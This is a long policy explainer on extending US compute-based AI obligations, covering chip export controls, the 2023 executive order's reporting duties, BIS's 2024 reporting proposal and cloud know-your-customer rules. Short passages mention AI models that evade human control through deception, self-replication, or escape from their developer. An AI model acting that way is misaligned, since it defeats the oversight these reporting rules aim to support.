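# Extending compute-based AI obligations from foreign buyers to domestic developers in the United States

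## What US chip export controls cover and what they leave out at home

The United States restricts which foreign buyers may obtain advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). A company in Shanghai needs US government approval to buy Nvidia's better processors, while a company in Texas can buy any number of them and train any model on them without a federal licence or a report to the office that enforces the export controls. Since 2023, officials, legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to place duties on domestic developers too, meaning companies that train AI models in the United States and are subject to US law. Most of these proposals would base these duties on how much computing power a developer uses.

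Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26, a figure that recurs in US proposals, is a hundred trillion trillion. An Nvidia H200, the chip that matters most in what follows, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Developers therefore use fast networking to join many chips into a *computing cluster* that can train one model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips and note that developers often rent this capacity from cloud companies because building it costs so much up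 front. A *compute threshold* is a quantity of training compute or cluster capacity above which a legal duty applies. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would apply to companies that can afford training on that scale, but not to a university lab.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is the government's permission to sell a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, issues licences for goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most goods leave the country without a licence. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The seller normally applies, and bears the legal risk of misjudging whether a licence is needed. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat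 each kind of application, such as with a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", in which BIS and other agencies decide on the facts.

The EAR cover exports, which leave the United States, and reexports, which go from one foreign country to another. They also cover a "transfer (in-country)", which the regulations define as a change of user or use within a single foreign country. These controls therefore do not apply when an American company buys a chip and keeps it in the United States.

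The regulations apply inside the United States in one case, the *deemed export*, which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. A chip designer in Austin may therefore need a licence to give restricted design files to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, even if the files stay in the office. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department went further in June 2026, requiring the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own US-based staff, access to two of its models. Both requirements apply only when a foreign person would receive access, so they don't cover an American team that trains a model on American-owned chips and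 shares nothing with foreigners, however large the training run.

### The controls since October 2022

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with cut-down versions that fell just under the limits, and a year later BIS changed the limits to cover them. BIS's main measure since then has been "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Controls have tightened over the long run, though the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says this happened "in fits and starts".

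The United States has also taken a large step to loosen the controls. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, but not the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, to "approved customers" in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the change into the regulations the next month. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to end users in China or Macau if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

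It is harder to establish how many chips have been delivered, because approvals far exceed reported deliveries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted approvals for 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) put recent H200 deliveries to Tencent and ByteDance at about 10,000 each. The Chinese government may be part of the reason for the gap. When Nvidia announced a licence for a small number of H200s in February, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) noted that it was still unclear whether Beijing would allow even those in.

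In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS said that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the EAR, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country. BIS's newest change, made on 19 November 2026, restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's analysis gives the cut-off as 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the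 cut-off by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several networked sites.

The same rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

### The same order from Shanghai, the Gulf and Texas

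Suppose three companies each order 2,000 servers from an American supplier, with eight H200 chips in each server, for a total of 16,000 chips per company. If a company runs its chips continuously at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, they will reach 10^26 operations in about six months.

The order from Shanghai needs a licence. To get case-by-case review, the supplier must submit a nine-part certification, much of which is meant to protect American customers. The supplier must show that the sale will not delay any US order or divert factory capacity from chips for US users. It must also show that its total sales of this chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, are no more than half of its sales to customers in the United States.

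The supplier must also confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the Shanghai company plans to rent the servers out, the supplier must verify limits on where model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may go afterwards. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States tests a sample of the chips before they are exported. BIS may still refuse the licence if the supplier meets these conditions. Nvidia's February licence also came with a 25 per cent duty.

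The presumption of denial applies again if the Shanghai company wants Blackwell chips instead, or if it wants the H200s for a subsidiary in Europe. The second case is odd, because the chips would be further from the Chinese military. Even for H200s going to Shanghai, none of the nine items concerns the size of the model the buyer plans to train. BIS controls the hardware, who uses it and some of what they may do with the results, but it does not limit training compute as such.

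Whether the Gulf order needs a licence depends on the buyer's country and on the company. In July 2026 the United States moved the United Arab Emirates into Country Group A:5, a list of its most trusted partners. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata) describes it as the first Arab country in that group. The UAE government and approved companies no longer need licences for AI chips and servers, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 and American companies that operate in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. G42 could therefore take all 2,000 servers without applying for a licence. A Saudi company would normally need one because BIS has long placed Saudi Arabia in Group D:4, and the November rule restored the licence requirement for that group.

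G42 would still have to watch its own customers. If it rented more than 12 million TPP, about a twentieth of this order, to companies headquartered in China, the November rule would apply and someone in the chain would need a licence. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network.

The Texan company signs a contract and takes delivery. Nobody applies for a licence, lists the cluster's users, describes its physical security or sends chips to a laboratory. If the company spends the next six months on a 10^26 training run, the export rules do not require it to tell BIS before or after. The export system counts the company's purchase only as part of a total. A supplier that wants to sell a chip to China must state how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, but does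 not have to name those customers.

The November rule exempts buyers with US headquarters from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, but only if the supplier meets certain reporting conditions. BIS would therefore receive information about an American company's servers in Malaysia that it does not receive about identical servers in the United States.

These omissions are deliberate. In the January rule, BIS cites the benefits of American leadership in AI as its reason for acting, and it included several of the conditions to give American buyers priority. Whether the Texan cluster is a gap depends on the danger being considered. If the concern is a foreign army with better AI, a large cluster in Texas is roughly what the policy is for. The data centre's location matters much less if the concern is that the model itself could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

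### Three statutes and four answers

Anyone who wants to extend duties to the Texan company needs a legal basis, and three statutes come up repeatedly. BIS rests its chip rules on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorises it to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. ECRA covers people who send controlled items abroad or release controlled technology to foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It can bind an American cloud company, but through that company's foreign customers. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) for domestic industry. The president can use it to direct production, fund it and survey companies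 for the national defense, even when no foreigner is involved. Lawyers disagree about how far any of the three applies to a company that trains a model in the United States.

The mildest proposed duty is reporting. The government would require a developer to disclose any training run or cluster above a compute threshold, and the Texan company would continue its work after filing the forms.

Another approach is to regulate the sellers of computing power. Under a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a cloud provider must verify its customers' identities, keep records and report some customers to the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for such checks on foreign customers only. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers also record and validate domestic customers who use computing power on the scale of the most advanced models.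 The Texan company in the example owns its servers, so a rule for cloud providers would not cover it unless the rule also applied to companies that supply their own computing power, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

A licensing requirement would go furthest. The company would need permission before assembling a cluster above a certain size, or before training or releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The Texan buyer would then be in a similar position to the buyer in Shanghai, because an American regulator could refuse permission.

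The remaining option is to leave the gap open, on the view that federal duties would slow American developers for too little gain in safety. This has broadly been federal policy since 2025, alongside state disclosure laws, voluntary testing and occasional orders to individual companies.

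## The case for federal reporting of large training runs

The main argument for making the Texan company report its training runs is that reports would give officials more time to prepare. Without them, officials may learn what a new model can do only when its developer announces it or somebody misuses it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the long-term effects of advanced AI, gave preparedness for rapid advances as its main reason for supporting federal reporting. Palisade Research argued similarly that the government needs information from developers to prepare for threats to national security and public safety.

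Reporting also burdens a company much less than a licence would, because a slow or mistaken official can't delay its training. Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI, praised the federal proposal as "narrow, non-burdensome" in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

A reporting requirement should appeal even to people who doubt that AI is very dangerous, since reports are partly a way to find out how dangerous it is. In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, found too little evidence to justify restricting models whose weights anyone can download, and wanted the government to build evidence and expertise first. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, disliked much of the federal proposal but agreed that data on the AI industry would help the government understand its capabilities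 and vulnerabilities.

### What the 2023 executive order required

The White House issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act.

One duty fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This was the order's term for a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model qualified if it could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. Safeguards against such uses did not take a model out of the definition. Its developer had to keep the government informed about:

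- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer that ran no such tests in that period would have had no results to report.

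The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. This covered cloud companies that rented out clusters but trained no models themselves. The order dealt separately with cloud companies' foreign customers.

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to define which models and computing clusters had to be reported, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences. The interim threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second.

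The threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data is a thousand times lower than the general one, but Encode Justice pointed out a problem with the word "primarily". Suppose one model's training data is 60 per cent biological, and a second model's is twice as large but only 40 per cent biological. If "primarily" means more than half, the lower threshold applies only to the first model, even though the second was trained on a third more biological data.

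### How an industrial survey became a reporting duty

The DPA gives the president broad power to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS.

BIS normally uses this authority to study a sector by sending companies a questionnaire about matters such as their suppliers, finances, employees and research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* requires companies to answer, even if they have promised a customer confidentiality. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), bureau head Alan Estevez presented AI reporting as an extension of this long-standing work.

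To use the power on AI developers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to connect them to national defense. In the proposed rule that followed the order, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build such models, whether the models are reliable enough for uses in which an error could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It must also prepare for adversaries and terrorists who use such models to develop weapons.

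Only the last of these reasons is close to what MIRI and Palisade Research worry about. BIS also wanted the information to decide whether to "stimulate development" of these models, which is nearly the opposite of what some advocates hoped for. Lawyers dispute whether the survey power extends this far.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that companies would have 30 days to respond, and quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that any company unwilling to comply was "a red flag for me".

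The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the task as complete three days after the survey went out. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which tracked the order's implementation, rated the task only "in progress", partly because the Commerce Department had not said which companies had to comply.

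### The September 2024 proposal

A single survey covers only one point in time, and BIS has to know which companies to send it to. The proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024 as Federal Register document 2024-20529, would have required companies to identify themselves and keep reporting.

It applied to any "covered U.S. person". The term took in American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and any individual located in the United States. Universities and informal groups counted too. Such a person had to notify BIS if they were doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

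- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second

The reporting trigger for a training run depended only on the amount of computation, so a company could not avoid filing by deciding that its model was harmless. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

Notifications were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each had to look six months ahead, so the April one would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions on the topics in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If its response was incomplete, it would have 14 days to supply what was missing. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification, and BIS could extend that deadline. A company that later had nothing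 to report still had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

The proposal narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the networking threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, and widened it by no longer requiring the machines to sit in a single data centre. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning joined by a chain of fast links, even if not directly. BIS did not explain the new threshold. Nvidia's systems built around its H100 chip typically use 400 Gbit/s links and the previous generation used 200, so a threshold of 300 separates the two.

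The proposal added no penalties of its own. Under the existing survey regulations, BIS can subpoena a company that fails to respond and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with a cluster this large, so enforcement would have to rely mainly on the court order and the threat of prison.

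### What a cluster of 10^20 operations per second can do

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second refers to peak speed, which no real training run reaches. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It would therefore take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the 10^26 operations at which a training run becomes reportable.

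The number of chips this takes depends on how one counts operations. The H100, like the H200 in the earlier example, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Its advertised speed doubles again with "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero, because the manufacturer counts the skipped multiplications as done. Calculations without this shortcut are called "dense".

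| Counting rule | Operations per second for one H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 | Days to reach 10^26 in dense 16-bit training at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | about 1 × 10^15 | about 100,000 | 29 |
| Dense 8-bit | about 2 × 10^15 | about 50,000 | 58 |
| Sparse 8-bit | about 4 × 10^15 | about 25,000 | 116 |

The same threshold can thus mean a cluster of 100,000 chips or one of 25,000. The executive order did not specify which figure to use. The proposed rule specified "without sparsity", which excludes the bottom row, but it did not choose between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. An owner of 60,000 H100s would be over the threshold if it is measured in 8-bit numbers and well under it if it is measured in 16-bit numbers. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest the 8-bit figure, because developers can do some training in that format, but a final rule should have specified which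 format applies.

BIS did settle how to count operations. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and the proposal counted each such step as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report half as much compute for the same run. Two trade associations, SIIA (2024) and CCIA (2024), wanted BIS to go further and follow the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that companies' figures would be comparable.

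The Texan company from the earlier example shows why the proposal had two triggers. Its 16,000 H200s have a peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic, a sixth of the cluster threshold. They stay below the threshold even under the counting rule that gives the highest figure. The company would not have had to report its chips, but it would have had to report its six-month training run if the total went above 10^26 operations. If it planned to stop at 9 × 10^25, after about five and a half months, it would not have had to report anything.

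### How often to report, and at what cost

In their public comments on the proposal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), SIIA and CCIA differed on timing, but none asked BIS to abandon the rule. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports every six months. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

Several supporters thought quarterly reports alone would be too slow, and an example shows why. Suppose a company that already owns a cluster of 100,000 H100s has no large run planned on 15 April but decides on 20 April to start one. It could finish a run of 10^26 operations by about 19 May without having to report it until 15 July, and its answers to BIS's questions might not arrive until the middle of August. BIS would already know about the cluster but would learn of the model roughly two months after training ended. Under an annual schedule,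 the gap could be most of a year.

MIRI therefore wanted companies to report an unplanned run promptly, for example within one business week. It noted that this would also remove an incentive to start risky runs just after a filing date. Palisade Research suggested a five-day deadline for reporting capability improvements with imminent implications for national defense. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed one week for dangerous capabilities the company had not expected (Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*).

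The trade associations argued for fewer reports mainly because of the workload. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year reporting. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 per quarterly filing. All three associations called the estimate of hours too low. The Chamber said a filing would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the data centres, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand for computing.

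Critics may well be right that BIS underestimated the hours reporting would take. But the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argued that compliance would cost little compared with training a large model or running a cluster, and this holds even if the estimate was far too low. Ten times the estimate would be about 3,300 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time employees, while 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion at an assumed $25,000 per chip. The workload is a reason to write clearer questions and to let companies skip what hasn't changed. CCIA and the Chamber both complained, fairly, that the proposal left unclear whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported.

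SIIA was also concerned about start-ups. BIS addressed this in the proposal, saying that every company it thought might exceed the thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company. Its cut-off for a small business was $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees, and a business of that size could not normally pay for a run of 10^26 operations. This answer may weaken with time, because BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as AI advanced. It said only that later updates to the thresholds "may limit" that increase, so start-ups would depend on BIS making those updates.

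Open-source projects present a different problem. The Center for Data Innovation argued that contributors often work informally and across borders, so it may be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the weights. A project this large would still need somebody to provide the cluster, and that provider could report the training run. But questions about who possesses the weights and how they are protected make little sense once a developer has published them. BIS would have needed separate questions for these projects.

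### Whether the reports would be safe, and true

Companies had better grounds for worrying about theft. The reports would put descriptions of several leading developers' security measures, test results and training plans in one place. The proposal did not require companies to hand over their model weights, but a description of how each company guards them would still be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information. It also criticised emailing an encrypted attachment and then emailing the password separately, since anyone who broke into the inbox would have both.

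Because the reports would be survey responses, the law already requires BIS to keep them confidential unless it finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. An official who wilfully discloses them without such a finding can go to prison for up to a year. This deters leaks by officials but does not stop hackers. The trade associations also wanted BIS to state explicitly that the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

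Supporters of the rule suggested ways to protect the reported information. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. MIRI proposed several tiers of confidentiality, with the strictest protection for the location of model weights and for algorithmic secrets, which it compared to weapons designs. It insisted that the sensitivity of the information did not justify weak reporting.

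MIRI's position is in tension with its request that BIS collect much more, including details of new training techniques and unpublished breakthroughs, because a thief would gain more from a larger collection. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed that BIS share safety-critical information with other bodies, which would also have increased the exposure.

SIIA's suggestion that BIS collect only what it needs for national defense seems the better starting point. A notice that a company plans a large run in August would give officials much of the warning advocates want and do limited damage if stolen. Detailed accounts of security measures are much more dangerous to hold. BIS could have inspected some of these at the company's offices instead of keeping copies, since the DPA also lets it inspect records and premises.

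Another worry was that reporting would lead to stricter rules. The law firm Dorsey (2024) wrote that the proposal restricted nothing by itself, but that the information could lead to further regulation of cross-border AI activities. Some supporters openly hoped for further measures. MIRI wrote that the information might help the government to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development", and it wanted companies to describe how they would shut down a cluster. Chaudhry wanted a national registry of large collections of chips, identity checks on domestic buyers, and eventually security features on the chips that could support licensing.

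A company that opposes licensing therefore has some reason to oppose reporting too. But the reports could also weaken the case for licences, if they showed that models were less dangerous than people feared.

Several supporters doubted that companies would report fully and honestly. A company might leave out an embarrassing test result, or choose testers who were unlikely to find one. Chaudhry wanted BIS to receive the raw test data, including unusual results, and anonymised information about the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest. Chaudhry, Palisade Research and IAPS all proposed a way for employees to contact BIS directly. Palisade Research also wanted BIS to interview staff every quarter and to require a short summary that non-experts could understand.

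These measures would make the reports more reliable, but they would also move the process from form-filling towards supervision, with higher costs for both sides. The Center for AI Policy accepted that even accurate reporting would not guarantee responsible behaviour. A company could tell BIS that its model had failed a safety test and release it anyway, because the proposal gave BIS no power to stop the release.

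### What the survey found, and what became of the proposal

Very little is public about the answers to the January 2024 survey. According to the White House's October 2024 fact sheet, *Key AI Accomplishments*, companies told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that both major developers and providers of computing power had responded. Judging by SIIA's comment, the questions covered performance benchmarks, when a company would pause development, and the role of outside evaluators.

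The government did not publish how many companies responded, how many runs or clusters they reported, or any dangerous capability they had found. Confidentiality may explain this. Even so, it is striking that more than seven months after sending out a compulsory survey, BIS could say only that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. BIS cited public research by Epoch AI, not its own survey, for its statement that the thresholds exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Advocates of reporting therefore can't point to a warning the survey produced or a decision it changed.

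BIS never issued a final rule. President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal. In February 2026 a tracker of Federal Register documents still listed it as a proposed rule, with no later document attached. BIS could hardly finalise the proposal as written, because it relies on the rescinded order for part of its authority and most of its content. The older survey regulations rest on the DPA and a 2012 order, so BIS could still use them to send AI developers another one-off questionnaire.

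## The case for making cloud providers identify their customers

A reporting duty relies on developers' honesty, and Heim and colleagues warn that companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. Developers often rent their chips from cloud companies, which could help check their reports. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into an approximate number of operations. Officials could therefore get much of what they need from a few cloud companies instead of searching for every developer.

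Banks must already verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for companies that provide computing power. They pointed out that American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, and that Microsoft had itself suggested such checks.

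Cloud access is also easier to control than hardware. Once a chip has left the country, the United States can't take it back or control how the buyer uses it, but a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access at any time. Egan and Heim therefore preferred monitoring Chinese customers of American clouds to banning them. They thought a ban would make American companies lose business and push China to develop its own supply.

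### A rule that began with hackers

The federal effort to require identity checks began as a response to hacking. On 19 January 2021, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose checks on foreign customers of American *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), the legal term for rented computing power, storage and networking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. It adds that some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were.

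The Commerce Department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it had not proposed a rule when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 two years later. Under that order, cloud companies would also have to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious ...", and make sure that foreign resellers checked identities too. The odd focus on hacking is probably there because both orders relied on IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, and the emergency in question concerned cyberattacks.

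BIS combined the two orders in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024, three days after it sent AI developers the compulsory survey.

### How a provider would check a customer

Suppose a robotics company in Singapore wants to rent servers from an American cloud company. Under the rule, whose text appears in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the cloud company would already have a written "customer identification program" suited to its size and risks. It would then take these steps:

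1. It finds out whether the customer and all its "beneficial owners" are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it.
2. Since this customer is foreign, it collects the company's name, address, country of incorporation and owners, its email address and telephone number, how it will pay, and where it will use the service from. It also records the internet addresses from which the customer manages the account.
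3. It verifies the identities before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both.
4. If it can't establish who the customer is, it follows its written procedures for refusing the account, restricting it or closing it.
5. It keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

BIS largely let providers choose how to verify customers, requiring only a "reasonable belief" that they knew each customer's true identity. BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers because checking them would be too burdensome.

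The provider would keep its customer records, including the Singaporean company's details, mainly so that investigators could request them after an attack. The government would not receive them automatically. Each provider would certify its program to the Commerce Department every year and report how many customers it had, how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, and who its foreign resellers were.

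A provider could avoid most of these duties by setting up an approved program to detect and prevent abuse of its services. The Secretary of Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and joined other companies in detecting abuse. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

### What the provider would report about a training run

If the Singaporean company wanted to train a large enough model, the provider would have to tell BIS within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The rule also covered less direct arrangements, such as an American cloud company investing in a foreign start-up partly through computing credits, if the company had reason to believe the start-up would use them to train such a model.

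The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the model's weights were protected and list any thefts of weights or similar incidents in the previous four years. A provider would often have to ask the customer for this, since billing records don't contain it. BIS could ask further questions, but the reporting provision gave it no power to stop the training.

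The proposal did not specify how large a model had to be. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them. Executive Order 14110 had set an interim test, which a model met only if it passed both of the order's general domestic thresholds, one for training runs and one for clusters. In this respect, the test was looser than the rule BIS proposed for American developers in September 2024, which required a report if either threshold was passed. A foreign customer that rented the 16,000 H200s from the earlier example for six months could exceed 10^26 operations without meeting the interim test, because the cluster was too small. An American developer doing the same would have had to report under the BIS proposal.

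The penalties were much heavier, however. Under IEEPA, the maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Renting 16,000 chips for six months is about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 per hour. A provider that failed to make a required report on a contract of that size could owe $280 million, whereas the maximum fine for ignoring a Defense Production Act survey is $10,000.

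### Resellers and the power to cut customers off

A rule for American providers alone would be easy to avoid if a foreign company could rent their servers wholesale and resell access without checking who its customers were. BIS therefore proposed that American providers deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own identification programs. If the Commerce Department asked for a reseller's written program, the provider would have to hand it over within ten days. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Resellers would also have to report large training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports on to BIS.

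Foreign subsidiaries of American providers were a larger gap. BIS said they did not count as American providers, after commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. The rule would probably not have covered a customer that signed with an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary for servers the subsidiary owned in Ireland.

The Secretary of Commerce could also impose "special measures" that went beyond identity checks. If the Secretary found that a foreign person had a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of supplying them to attackers, the Secretary could prohibit providers from serving that person or set conditions for doing so. The Secretary could do the same for customers in a foreign country where a significant number of people used the services for attacks or supplied them to attackers. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary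 extended it.

These measures would have been slow to take effect. Under the text of the rule, providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, although BIS wrote in its explanation that a measure would take effect 30 days after publication. A hacker who changes servers within days could have moved well before either period ended. The measures would have worked better against an established reseller or a company with a long training run under way.

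### Why Americans would have to identify themselves

The rule concerned foreign customers, but a provider can't identify them without asking every customer. According to the National Law Review, the rule implied that providers should treat every potential customer as foreign until they had information showing otherwise. A customer's own claim to be American would not be enough, because the provider had to use "reasonable due diligence" to check it.

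It was less clear how much Americans would have to disclose. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that providers would collect a minimum set of data from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones. However, the text of the rule required that set only from foreign customers and owners, and let each provider decide what it needed to identify Americans. A cautious provider would probably have collected the same information from everyone.

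Some American companies would also have gone through the procedure for foreign customers. Suppose a start-up in Boston has a Canadian co-founder who lives in Toronto and owns 30 per cent of the shares. The cloud provider would have to verify her identity because she is a foreign beneficial owner. If she moved to Boston, the provider would no longer have to do so, because the definition of a US person included anyone located in the United States.

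Once a provider established that the customer and its owners were US persons, the rest of the rule no longer applied. If the Texan company from the earlier example rented its 16,000 chips instead of buying them, the provider would know the company's identity but would not have to report its training run to BIS. The rule would therefore have created most of the system needed to monitor domestic developers without using it for that purpose.

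### Proposals that covered domestic customers

Egan and Heim proposed applying the checks to large customers of any nationality. Providers would examine only customers with enough computing power to train a frontier model, as defined by a threshold that the government would review regularly. Their scheme would therefore exempt a foreign student renting one server, who would fall under the BIS rule. It would cover an American company training a frontier model, which would not be reportable under the BIS rule.

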